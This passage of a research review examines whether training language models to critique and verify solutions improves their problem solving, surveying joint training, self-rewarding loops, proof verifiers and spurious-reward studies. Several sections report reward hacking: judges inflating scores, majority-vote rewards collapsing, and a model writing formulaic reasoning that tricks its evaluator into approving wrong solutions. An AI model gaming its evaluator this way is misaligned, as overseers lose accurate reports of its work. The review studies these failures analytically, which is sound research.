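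The comparison is fairer when both models use the same pairwise tournament. The jointly trained model then led by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench, and its lead on single attempts was less than a point smaller. Most of its advantage after selection therefore came from writing better programs. Training in pairwise judgment seems to have done little to improve selection, perhaps because the solving-only model was already fairly good at comparing programs.

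### Smaller gains in mathematics

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added verification tasks to a training run without removing any solving tasks. They trained base versions of Qwen2.5 on 8,523 problems from MATH with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses a second network to predict rewards. For every eight solving tasks, the model also judged one of its own recent solutions, so verification made up a ninth of the total. Both kinds of task went into the same batch with no separate weight.

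A correct boxed answer scores 1, a wrong boxed answer −0.5, and an answer without a box −1. When the model judges a solution, it has to predict this score exactly. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with each version judging its own solutions.

| Model | Solving: one reward | Solving: both | Verification: one reward | Verification: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
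| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that adding a reward for verification consistently improves solving. The gains of 0.4 to 1.2 points come almost entirely from the two competition tests, AMC23 and AIME24, which have 40 and 30 problems. On the other three benchmarks, the average changed by −0.2 points for the smallest model, −0.4 for the middle one and +0.2 for the largest. Solving on these three stayed about level even though the joint run had about an eighth more outputs to learn from.

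They also looked for words such as "verify" in the solutions. One problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The 7B model trained only to solve problems gave 222 and checked it for divisibility by 2 and 3. The jointly trained model gave 2,220 and correctly checked for divisibility by 10 and 3. Among solutions with such words, the jointly trained models were 1.7 to 6.5 points more accurate. However, the two types of model used these words on different sets of problems, so the gap may partly reflect which problems prompted a check.

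In *From Solving to Verifying*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on both solving and verification. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions and one verdict on each solution, and the verdicts entered the GRPO objective with a weight of 0.2. Averaged over four benchmarks, solving accuracy rose from 28.1% to 38.4% with the solving reward alone and to 38.5% with both rewards. Joint training reached about the same accuracy but required twice as many outputs per problem, and Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation.

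One way to reduce this overhead is to have the model solve and verify in a single output. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026), the model answers a question about an image and then scores its own answer between 0 and 1.

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a general reward model gives only small gains when it selects among answers from a model trained for a specific kind of reasoning, because those answers differ from the ones the reward model learned to judge. They therefore trained the solver to verify its own answers within the same reinforcement learning run. Chen and colleagues later reran this approach under the name Mixed-Train, and it did worse at every model size than their own schedules, Verify-Init and Verify-Alter.

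### What one fixed verdict would score

The verification gains in mathematics look much larger than the solving gains, but the tests are easy to misread because a model that approves all of its own solutions gets a verification accuracy equal to its solving accuracy. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the models trained only to solve did barely better than this at verification. They scored 26.8%, 35.8% and 46.6%, while approving everything would have scored 24.0%, 32.5% and 41.7%.

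A weak solver can score well as a verifier by rejecting every answer. The jointly trained 1.5B model solved 24.4% of problems, so rejecting everything would have been right up to 75.6% of the time, slightly more than its actual 74.5%. On AIME24 it judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly, but about 97% of those solutions were wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored higher. The larger models showed more skill at verification. Rejecting everything would have scored at most 66.5% for the 3B model and 57.1% for the 7B model, and they beat those figures by at least 8 and 12 points, respectively. Weighting a vote among four answers by the 7B model's verdicts scored 1.9 points higher than an ordinary majority vote.

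The result reported by Wang, Liu and colleagues fails the same check. They found that training on solving alone raised self-verification from 16.2% to 32.9%, and that joint training raised it to 37.1%. But the solving-only model would have scored 38.4% by approving all its solutions, and the jointly trained one 38.5%. The untrained model's 16.2% is lower than it would have scored by approving everything or rejecting everything, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable verdict. Learning the required format and approving more answers could explain the whole rise, without any transfer from solving to critique. The additional gain from joint training also comes mostly from one small test, AMC23, where verification rose from 25% to 40%, or six problems. Without that test, the average gain is 0.7 points.

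### Fresh solutions to judge

Two of the experiments varied the source of the solutions the model judges. Liu and colleagues replaced the model's current solutions with a set saved from a finished solving-only run. Solving accuracy stayed about the same, but self-verification was much worse. Singh and colleagues used the untrained model to generate the pairs in advance, and accuracy after selection fell on all three code benchmarks. A verifier seems to need practice on the kind of solution it will later judge.

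Solving may depend less on this. Critique-Coder learned from another model's programs, prepared before training, and still became a better solver, even though it could not verify its own programs well enough to select among them.

The table gives changes relative to solving-only training, in points, with model sizes in order. Solving scores are for single attempts.

| Training | Reward mixture | Model | Change in solving | Change in verification | Compute matched |
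|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Critiques replace 20% of solving tasks | Qwen3-4B, 8B | +1.5, +1.7 | Not measured; selecting among its own programs did not help the 4B model | Yes, by number of outputs |
| Singh and colleagues | Four programs and four pairwise judgments, equal weight | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +2.7 to +8.7 | Selection on LiveCodeBench better by less than 1 | Yes, by number of outputs |
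| Liu and colleagues | One verification task added per eight solving tasks | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3B, 7B | +0.4, +1.0, +1.2 | +47.7, +38.5, +22.6, partly from rejecting more | No, about an eighth more outputs |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, as rerun by Chen and colleagues | Both rewards in every step | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3B, 7B-Instruct | +0.9, 0.0, −1.7 | – | Number of steps only |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | One verdict per solution, weight 0.2 | Qwen2.5-3B | +0.1 | +4.2, but below blanket approval | No, twice as many outputs |

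## Self-rewarding loops, in which a model's judgments train its answers

In a self-rewarding loop, a model judges its own answers and then trains on those judgments. The joint training runs in the previous section took their rewards from known answers or tests, but a self-rewarding loop can also use questions without a known answer. Several published loops made models better at answering questions, including some in mathematics. Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing better training data, because the models' judgment improved little after their first supervised judging examples. Loops with no outside check also tend to collapse if training goes on long enough.

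### Two ways for judgment to improve answers

A model uses the same weights to judge and to answer, so practice at judging may change its answers and can improve them. This is what critique-to-solving transfer means throughout this report.

Judgment can also improve answers through selection. A more accurate judge picks better answers for the model to learn from, and the model then improves through ordinary practice at solving problems. This would work equally well if the judge were a separate model.

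Experimenters can measure the effect of shared weights by testing the model's answers right after judge training, before it trains on answers it has selected. They can measure the effect of selection by running the loop with a separate, equally accurate judge. Some of the papers below report answer quality right after judge training, but none reports results with a separate judge of equal accuracy.

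### One round of the loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version of the loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers to general requests and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they used an earlier version of the same model, not a stronger one, to write a short critique and a score out of 5 for each of a set of answers that people had ranked. They kept the judgments whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

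At the start of each round, a fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new requests in the style of the human examples. The model in training writes four answers to each request and scores every answer three times. Suppose the average scores are 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.7. The answer with 4.3 becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, the one with 2.7 becomes the rejected answer $y_l$, and the other two are not used. If all four averages are equal, the request provides no training data.

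The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy of the model from the start of the round, and $\beta$, which was 0.1, controls how closely training ties the model to that copy. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference copy. The judgments only label the answers, and the model gets no further practice at writing them.

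The updated model then writes and judges the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds after the supervised stage, using 3,964 pairs in one and 6,942 in the other.

### Better answers, but not in mathematics

The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 requests against GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people did.

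| Version of Llama 2 70B | Win rate | Judging accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 56.8 |
| Trained on human answers only | – | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| Trained on human answers and judging examples | 9.9 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| After one round of the loop | 15.4 | 80.4 | 59.3 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The loop doubled the win rate, and the researchers also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 requests. Some of the rise in the GPT-4 scores may come from length, because the average answer became more than twice as long and automatic judges tend to favour long answers.

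The judging examples alone had almost no effect on general answers. In a direct comparison, the model trained with them won 30.5% of the time, the model trained without them won 30.9%, and the rest were ties. But the loop still depended on them. When Yuan and colleagues ran it without judging examples, the model often failed to give a usable score, and its scores clustered around 4. The two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 training pairs, and the resulting models were much weaker. The judging examples therefore helped through selection, by producing more and better training pairs.

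The exception is GSM8K, where adding 1,630 judging examples raised the score from 50.7% to 60.3%, or about 126 more problems solved. Training on human answers alone had lowered the base model's score by 6.1 points, so much of the gain is recovery, but the final score is still 3.5 points above the base model's. Each judging example gives a short justification followed by a number, which may have restored the model's tendency to reason before giving a final answer. On MT-Bench, however, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the mathematics score hardly changed (3.00 to 3.05) and the reasoning score fell from 5.30 to 4.35.

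The loop then lowered the GSM8K score by 2.6 points over two rounds. It also did little for mathematics and logical reasoning on AlpacaEval, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that it mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The scoring instructions could also explain these results, because they award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but do not require the judge to check whether the answer is correct. The wrong solution to the cable problem is relevant, complete and clearly written, so it could easily score 4.

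Judging accuracy rose by 3.0 points during the loop, although the loop contained no judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model judges better when it follows instructions better. The gain is small next to the 13.6 points gained from training on judging examples. The test set is also small. Its 541 answers, about 2.85 per request, form roughly 500 pairs, so 3 points is about 15 pairs.

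### Training the judge as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued that this loop does too little to improve the judge. If the answers improve and the judge does not, the judge will eventually fail to tell good answers from better ones, or the model will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They therefore added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

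The loop started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and judged every answer 11 times. For each request, the meta-judge compared the judgments of the answer whose scores varied most. The judgments it rated highest and lowest became a DPO pair for training the judge, alongside the usual pairs of answers. To keep answers from growing longer, each answer pair used the shortest of the highly scored answers as the preferred one and the longest of the poorly scored answers as the rejected one.

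The table compares this with a loop that trains only the answers and also controls length. The win rates are corrected for length. Judge agreement is the share of 170 fixed answer pairs on which the model agreed with GPT-4.

| Stage | Win rate: answers only | Win rate: answers and judge | Judge agreement: answers only | Judge agreement: answers and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.47 | 25.47 | 51.48 | 51.48 |
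| Round 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 56.54 | 56.54 |
| Round 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 52.67 | 55.05 |
| Round 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 55.65 | 58.63 |
| Round 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 52.97 | 57.44 |

Training the judge led to a final win rate about 4 points higher. But the lead was less than a point after round 3, and the two runs used different length settings in round 4. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, with overlapping confidence intervals.

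Round 1 gives a rough estimate of the effect of shared weights, because both runs used the same judge to choose answers in that round, so better selection cannot explain the difference between them. The run that also trained on judgments finished only 0.9 points ahead. The supervised judging examples had a similarly small effect. Training on them brought the win rate to 25.5%. The starting model's published rate was 22.9%, but Wu and colleagues measured it at 24.6% in their own setup, so the gain was 0.9 points.

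The judge improved only slightly, although the method is meant to improve it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with GPT-4 on 55.95% of the fixed pairs before any of this training, so the final judge agreed on just two or three more pairs out of 170. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% to 66.6% by round 2, then fell to 63.0% by round 4.

Wu and colleagues also tried a separate judge, a 34-billion-parameter reward model called Starling. After one round, the win rate was 24.6% with Starling, compared with 27.9% when the model judged its own answers. They suspect that Starling favoured long answers. Because the two judges have different biases, the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, but it does show how much the choice of judge matters.

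Performance in mathematics again improved only slightly. The meta-judge could compare a judgment with the scoring instructions, but those instructions were unchanged, and it had no way of checking whether an answer was correct.

### Comparing single steps in mathematics

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the loop to mathematics by having the model compare individual steps. They had found that GPT-4o's comparisons of two candidate steps agreed with human judgments 88% of the time, but its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time.

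Zhang, Liu and colleagues use a loop that builds a solution one step at a time. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The best and worst candidates become a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the best one. They applied the loop to base versions of Qwen2.5-Math after supervised training on about 29,000 solutions and 4,200 judgments of steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

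| Model and unit of judgment | After supervised training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Over three rounds, judging steps raised the smaller model's score by 4.4 points and the larger model's by 4.7. Judging whole solutions raised the smaller model's score by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.3. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the two small competition tests, AIME24 and AMC23. On the other four benchmarks, judging steps added 2.6 and 1.3 points for the smaller and larger models, respectively, while judging whole solutions added 0.9 and 0.2.

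Accuracy at judging steps hardly changed over these rounds, going from 92.8% to 92.2% in the 7B model and starting and ending at 95.6% in the 72B model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues interpret a small dip and recovery as a sign that better mathematics eventually brings better judgment, but the 7B model's recovery from its low point was only three of the 500 test pairs. The models therefore got better at solving problems without getting better at judging steps, which suggests that a loop can work for at least three rounds without improvement in judging. The test may also have been too easy to reveal progress, because it included only pairs on which two other models had agreed.

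Most of the 7B model's skill in judging also came from those two models. One was a step verifier that the researchers had trained on PRM800K, a public set of labelled solution steps. The other was OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, which wrote the explanations. The supervised stage raised the 7B model's judging accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%, and the loop had no further outside help.

### How a loop comes to reward the wrong thing

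A model can learn to earn high scores from a flawed judge without improving its answers. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in the meta-judge. When two judgments differed in score, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices pushed the judge's average score from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from mediocre ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

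Other loops replace the written judgment with a simpler signal, such as whether an answer matches the most common answer among the model's attempts. Suppose five of eight attempts at the cable problem give 42 and three give the correct 34. Under GRPO, each wrong attempt gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each right one about −1.29, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

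*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same failure in practice. After extended training on majority votes, the reward jumped while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. The model had learned to give consistent answers regardless of whether they were right.

Some loops reward self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence in its own output. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model quickly learned to exploit a fixed copy of itself that scored its confidence, but training remained stable when the scorer was updated along with the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting it tested, possibly because it trained models for longer. It also found that rewards based on majority votes worked only for Qwen models specialised in mathematics, whose most common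 answers are more often correct before this training.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a loop in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. These guarantees concern confidence rather than critique, so they do not settle whether written judgments are safer.

The closest evidence on judgments comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), in which a model's reward depends on how an evaluator answers questions about its output. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose strongly at first but much later fell sharply, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led the evaluator to answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the known answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

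Yuan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran their loops for only two to four rounds, which may have been too few for this kind of failure to appear.

### A verifier for proofs

The most developed system of this type, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, writes and checks mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train it on problems that have no final answer to check. They first needed a reliable verifier, because models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

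They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the verifier earns

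$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided its output has the required form. Training uses GRPO.

A verifier can earn this reward even when its critique is wrong. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step assumes what it should prove. A verifier that misses this flaw, invents an error in the first step and gives a score of 0 still earns the full reward. A solver that tried to repair the proof from this critique would waste effort on a sound step.

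Shao and colleagues added a second check to close the loophole. Experts graded a set of the verifier's critiques on whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented flaw lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average grade of the critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades, so some of the rise could reflect critiques that earn higher grades from it without being more accurate.

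This second check began with human labels, unlike the meta-judge of Wu and colleagues. That difference may explain why the check improved the critiques instead of inflating the scores.

### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

The proof generator starts from the trained verifier's weights, so any skill gained from critique training could carry over directly. The verifier then acts as the generator's reward model.

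Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same output tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore reward both parts. The generator writes a proof and a self-assessment with its own score $s'$, and the verifier supplies the score $s$. The reward is

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, m,$$

where $m$ is the grade for the written assessment and the output again needs the required form. The table shows the reward when $m$ is 1.

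| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof failed and nothing for claiming that the failed proof is correct. A good proof increases the reward much more than an honest assessment does, so the best strategy is to find and repair flaws before finishing. But the reward treats the verifier's score as ground truth, so if the verifier misses a type of error, the generator has no incentive to report it.

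### New proofs as harder verification data

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and proofs that the verifier misjudges are useful for training the verifier further. Having experts label every such proof would be slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling.

For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent critiques. Several meta-verifications then check each critique that reports a flaw, and a majority must confirm the critique. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest score the proof received, that score becomes the label. If no critique reports a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

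The method works because repeated critiques find errors that a single critique would miss. If one critique has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw, at least one of 16 independent critiques will find it 97% of the time. Confirming a reported flaw is also easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, these labels fully replaced expert ones. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but do not give a figure.

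Each round trains the verifier first and then the generator. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model already fine-tuned on both tasks, so skills can also transfer from solving to critique.

### Strong results without the ablation

Experts graded the final model's best proofs from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the highest human score was 90.

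These scores required a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques in all. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs, in up to 16 rounds of up to 512 revisions each. The results therefore measure writing, checking and revising together, and are weak evidence of how well the model does in a single attempt.

Shao and colleagues tested single attempts on 91 problems of their own, and their model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. However, their own verifier graded the proofs, and only their model had been trained to score well on it.

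The same caution applies to self-verification, because the verifier again did the scoring. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the proofs that the generator rated highest scored well above its average proof. The expert grading offers some independent support, since the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs when it did not fully solve a problem.

None of the experiments isolates transfer from critique to solving. The generator could have improved because it started from a verifier's weights, because it practised assessing its own proofs, or because the verifier gave it a good reward signal. Separating these explanations would take at least two more runs. One would start the generator from the weights the verifier had before its training, and keep the same verifier as reward model. The other would reward only the proofs, not the generator's assessments of them. Shao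 and colleagues report neither run, and they do not test the verifier as a solver before generator training begins.

### The same loop with an outside check

A training loop can improve a solver even if the solver never judges anything. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, using a program to select which solutions to keep.

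The program first compares the final answer with the known one. It then recalculates the arithmetic with a computer algebra library, looks for quantities that change without explanation, and applies simple rules, such as that the number of people can't be negative. One rejected solution stated that 9 × 5 is 50 but still reached the correct answer, 45, so checking only the final answer would have kept it.

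Zhang compared this with three simpler rules. In every round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. The table shows the share kept in the first round and the accuracy after the fifth.

| Solutions kept | Share kept | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 80.5 | 45.5 |
| One per problem, at random | 12.5% | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Those with the most common answer | 80% | 85.1 | 48.0 |
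| Those with the correct answer | 78% | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| Those that pass every check | 52% | 91.0 | 51.2 |

With the full set of checks, the MATH-500 score rose by 5.7 points, although all the training problems came from GSM8K. The model wrote no critiques and received no training in judgment, so the whole gain came from training on selected solutions. The gain is about as large as those from the mathematical self-rewarding loop of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, so an improvement of that size in a loop is not evidence of transfer from critique to solving.

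The starting scores are suspiciously low. Chen, Ma and colleagues measured 78.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that writes short solutions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking reasons at length, but Zhang limited its outputs to 2,048 tokens at test time, so many of its attempts were probably cut off. The solutions it trained on had at most 1,536 tokens, so the loop may have taught it to finish within the limit. That would not explain why the run with full checks did better than the run that checked only answers, since both trained on short solutions. The difference between them on MATH-500 was 5 points, or 25 problems.

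The checks are also less strict than the paper's title suggests. A solution passes the arithmetic check if at least 80% of the calculations that the program can read are correct, or if it contains no readable calculations.

Zhang also used the checks to form DPO pairs in which the preferred solution was sound and the rejected one reached the right answer through faulty steps. Training on these pairs added only 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH-500. The DPO loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.684, so the training had changed the model very little.

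## Why critique training might improve solving

Five explanations could account for better solving after critique training, and several may be true at once. The large gains on Qwen base models seem to come mostly from ability the models already had. The smaller gains from verdicts alone are consistent with the idea that judging a solution often requires solving the problem again, though one experiment is hard to explain that way. A teacher's solutions, a habit of catching errors and shorter outputs each explain only some of the results.

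### The critiques contain a teacher's solutions

Critique training might improve solving because critiques can contain parts of a solution. If so, a stronger teacher should produce a larger gain, training on the teacher's own solutions should work at least as well, and training on targets without solution steps should not help.

The teacher's strength matters, as Wang, Yue and Chen found when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini. But training on GPT-4o's critiques produced better solvers than training on its solutions, and small Qwen models gained a little from verdicts, which contain no solution steps.

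The experiment on the sail problem is also hard to explain this way. Wang, Nie and colleagues found that training on critiques of attempts at that one problem improved solving, whereas training on correct solutions by the same teachers did not. Both datasets contained the teachers' method for solving the problem, but only the critiques contrasted it with many different mistakes.

### Judging can mean solving the problem again

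A judge can check an answer by working through the problem on its own. Rewarding correct verdicts would then train solving too, even though the judge's own solution is never graded. Transfer should be strongest where judging and solving require nearly the same work.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen. The judge solves the problem correctly with probability $p$ and accepts the given answer if it matches its own. If the given answer is wrong and the judge also makes a mistake, the judge repeats the given answer with probability $m$. When half the given answers are right, the accuracy of the verdicts is

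$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p + 1 - (1-p)\,m\,\big].$$

The table lists every case for $p = 0.6$ and $m = 0.2$.

| Given answer | Judge's own answer | Verdict | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | 1 | 0.30 |
| Right | Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect | 1 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Incorrect | 1 | 0.16 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Correct | 0 | 0.04 |

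The judge's verdicts are right 76% of the time. If its solving accuracy rises to 70%, its verdict accuracy rises to 82%, so rewarding correct verdicts can favour better solving. The signal is noisier than a direct reward for solving because wrong solutions can still lead to correct verdicts, as 40% of them do in this example. On the cable problem, a judge that answers 36 and a judge that answers 34 will both reject 42 and earn the reward.

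GRPO weakens the signal further because it compares each verdict only with others on the same given answer. When that answer is wrong, each verdict has a 92% chance of being right, so about half of all groups of eight verdicts contain no mistakes ($0.92^8 \approx 0.51$) and provide no training signal. Most of the training signal for better solving comes from given answers that are right, which the judge accepts only if it solves the problem correctly.

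Shared errors make the judge less accurate. With $m = 0.6$ and $p$ still at 0.6, verdict accuracy falls from 76% to 68%. Self-verification is difficult partly because a model that overlooked the word "each" once may well overlook it again. A better solver can even accept a larger share of its own wrong answers, as Lu and colleagues found after post-training. If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.75 while $m$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that share rises from 8% to 15%.

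The formula assumes that the judge solves the problem independently, apart from the shared errors that $m$ describes. It also assumes that problems are equally hard whether the given answer is right or wrong. But real judges may be swayed by the answer they see, and wrong answers come mostly from harder problems. Suppose the judge solves 80% of the problems where the given answer is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With $m = 0.2$, its accuracy is then 84% instead of 76%, because it can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one.

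Several results fit this explanation. In Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, critiques improved solving most on the word tasks, where checking a list takes almost the same work as producing it. A judge can reject a program by finding one input on which it fails, and in Ruan and colleagues' experiments, training on critiques of programs alone did not improve the average score across five tests. UnifiedReward-Think became much better at judging general answers and images but slightly worse at solving physical problems, which such judging rarely requires.

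But many models do not seem to judge this way without training. In the formula, the share of wrong answers the judge rejects is always at least as large as the share of right answers it accepts. GPT-4.1 instead approved almost every step in competition solutions, right or wrong. The formula covers final answers rather than steps, but a judge that reworked each step should not have approved so many errors.

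Verdict training may therefore first teach a model to solve the problem before judging, and only then reward it for solving more accurately. This would explain why verification improves so much more than solving. In the formula, one extra point of solving accuracy adds at most one point of verdict accuracy. If the 1.5B model that Chen and colleagues trained on verdicts gained three points in solving, that accounts for at most three of the 16.7 points it gained in verification. The rest must come from something else, such as a new habit of comparing answers or better use of the required format.

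*VeriThinker* is the strongest evidence against the explanation that critique training improves solving by giving models practice at it. It trained models to output only verdicts, so they could not practise solving in writing, yet three Qwen2.5 models still improved on MATH-500. However, they may have done some of the solving internally.

### The ability was already there

Critique training may draw out skills that a model learned in pretraining but rarely uses, or may correct the form of its answers. If so, the gain should depend more on the starting model than on the content of the training data. It should be large for base models with extensive pretraining in mathematics and small for models already trained to answer well.

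In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how large such an effect can be. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve problems, with rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
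| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and it rewarded outputs that matched that answer. Some of those answers were close to the right one, and matching them still required the model to finish its solution and state an answer. Random rewards are harder to explain because they contain no information about the solution.

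Much of the gain came from writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy.

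A prompt can produce a similar effect without training. Starting every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15.0 points, more than half the gain from correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same group, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved on the default prompt by 19.4%.

Random rewards rarely helped other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with random or wrong-answer rewards, and OLMo 2 improved clearly only when the reward was correct. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from most of the flawed rewards, but the smaller models gained less from random rewards. The Python prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so encouraging the same habit in a different model can hurt its performance.

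In a revised version of the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to GRPO's clipping rule. Random advantages average out to zero, so without clipping the updates should have no consistent direction. The rule limits each increase in a token's probability to a fixed fraction of its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Training may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced the same steady gain over 650 steps.

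Later papers disagree about the cause and about which models benefit:

- *Reasoning or Memorization* attributes the gains to test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, both scored zero. The paper also found that the official chat format lowered the base model's initial score, so part of the apparent gain was the model getting used to the format.
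- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that these rewards trigger memorised answers, and traces the effect to particular layers of the model.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and conclude that contamination is not the whole cause. They argue that clipping makes outputs more predictable but provides no useful learning signal. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.

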